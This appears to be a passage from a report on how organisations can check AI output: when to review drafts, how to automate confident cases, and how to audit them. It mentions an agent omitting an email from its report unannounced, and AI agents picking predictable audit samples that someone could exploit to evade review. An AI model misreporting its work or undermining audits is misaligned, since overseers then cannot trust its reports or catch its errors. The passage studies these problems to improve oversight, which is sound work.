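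All of these failures happened because the reviewer didn't look up a line that exposed the error. Whenever it did, it corrected the figure. Adding an instruction to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment tested one model whose instructions stated its costs, so it is not direct evidence about people. The planted errors may also have been easier to find than natural ones. Lijo could not compare the two because the AI that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

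### Where the model's assumptions fail

The model assumes that each draft has at most one important error. The agent's expense report had ten (two false accusations and eight missed claims), and a checker who stops after finding the first will miss the others. The model also assumes that repairs always work and that checkers never raise false alarms. The mammogram and code-review studies showed how much trouble false alarms can cause.

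A more serious problem is the assumption that a long enough check will find any error. If the agent left an email out of its report without saying so, κ is infinite unless the manager has access to the folder.

Lijo concludes that over-trusting an AI never leads people to check more or let fewer errors through, and this holds for any relation between checking time and detection. The conclusion that the rate of escaped errors stays constant as the AI improves is less robust. If a checker stops at the first error found, slightly more errors escape when the AI is better. An error remains in 0.60% of drafts when the AI is wrong 30% of the time, and in 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time.

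For people, the increase could be larger, because κ may rise as errors become rarer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when one image in ten showed one, and a smaller share when such cells were more common. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate, because most of them made the same mistake.

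Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on those with known answers. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images from 20% to 50% reduced misses on the rest, where the share stayed at 20%. Planted errors, already suggested for testing code reviewers, might similarly help people who check written reports, though nobody has shown this.

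### Automating the cases in which the AI is confident

In Lijo's model, every draft is equally likely to be wrong. If an AI can identify which of its answers are doubtful, a reviewer can apply the same rule to each answer separately. With the numbers above, an answer with a 0.2% chance of being wrong is not worth checking, and one with a 20% chance is worth 16 minutes of checking. The MASAI trial assigned radiologists on a similar principle, though a person still looked at every mammogram.

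*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested ways to divide such work between people and AI. The researchers asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

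Participants were right more often than the AI when it gave a statement between about a 33% and 69% probability of being true, and less often outside that range. At 50%, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was at 50%.

In a second experiment, with about 2,000 people, the researchers compared several ways of dividing the work. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, people saw only the rest.

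| Who decides | Statements judged correctly | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI if confident, otherwise people alone | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about saved more than half of the human time and made the results more accurate. Showing people the AI's probability in the remaining cases made no significant difference. Compared with the AI alone, the last arrangement took about 21 minutes of human time for each extra correct answer, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than that time.

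As AI improves, human checking improves accuracy less. In the August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged 86.4% of statements correctly with web access. The best arrangement would still send 139 of every 1,000 statements to people, but only about four more would be judged correctly. The estimate assumes that people respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

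### The problem of confident errors

Under this arrangement, nobody checks the AI's confident errors. A rough calculation from the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that about 133 of every 1,000 statements would still be labeled wrong, and that no person would have seen roughly 80 of those. The true number is probably lower, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

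Sending these cases to people would not have helped in this experiment, because people were less accurate on them than the AI. A specialist with better evidence might do better. For instance, the manager could phone a hotel about a claim the agent confidently accepted.

The arrangement also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that models from six developers gave a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. Under a revised scoring, the share was about half. A model that is confident about nearly everything will be confident in most of its errors, so this does not prove that the models' confidence was useless.

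Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, give stronger grounds for doubt. They used GPT-5-mini's confidence to decide which questions to send to people, across tasks that ranged from science questions to detecting deception. This raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. The researchers could not identify those questions from the AI's confidence because it was similar for right and wrong answers. An organisation should therefore test whether an AI's confidence predicts its errors on a given task before using it to decide which cases people review.

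### Random audits of automated cases

An organisation can estimate how many confident errors go undetected by having people check a random sample of the automated cases. Jarmak recommends including extra cases of the kinds the system is likely to get wrong, then reweighting the results to match the real mix. Suppose foreign-currency claims make up 5% of all expense claims but half of the sample, and the auditor finds errors in 10% of the foreign-currency claims and 1% of the others. The error rate in the sample is 5.5%, but reweighting gives an overall rate of about 1.5%.

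In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) used records of online payments to simulate a company that could approve low-risk payments automatically only while audits showed that fewer than 2% of them were fraudulent. In one case, 6,643 audits had found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. After an allowance for chance, the upper estimate was 1.9%, so automatic approval could continue.

An intermediate audit rate worked best. When the company audited 5% of payments, people had to examine 27.0% of all payments, because there was often too little evidence to justify automation. When it audited 10%, that share fell to 23.2%. When it audited 30%, the share rose to 37.6%, because the audits themselves took up so much staff time.

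Audit results also go out of date, since fraudsters change their methods and some frauds are discovered weeks later. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change. The company could automate 84.4% of payments if it assumed no change, but only 5.4% if it allowed for the fraud rate rising by 0.05 percentage points a day.

The sample must also be truly random, and an AI agent is a poor choice to draw it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked four models to send about 1% of customer requests to a person at random. In one test with 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol chose 17, all from the 18 with the lowest identification codes. Someone who knew this pattern and could choose their code could avoid every audit. In an earlier test of the same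 size, the other three models chose four, two and none. All four models followed the instruction almost perfectly when the researchers supplied a random number with each request, so an ordinary program should draw the sample.

Even a well-sampled audit of 1% of automated cases finds only about 1% of their errors, so its main use is to show whether automation should continue. When errors take very long to fix, an organisation may never complete enough audits to justify automation. If a missed error took a year's work (about 100,000 minutes) to fix, Lijo's threshold would fall to 0.005%, and the organisation would need about 60,000 audits without an error before it could stop checking.
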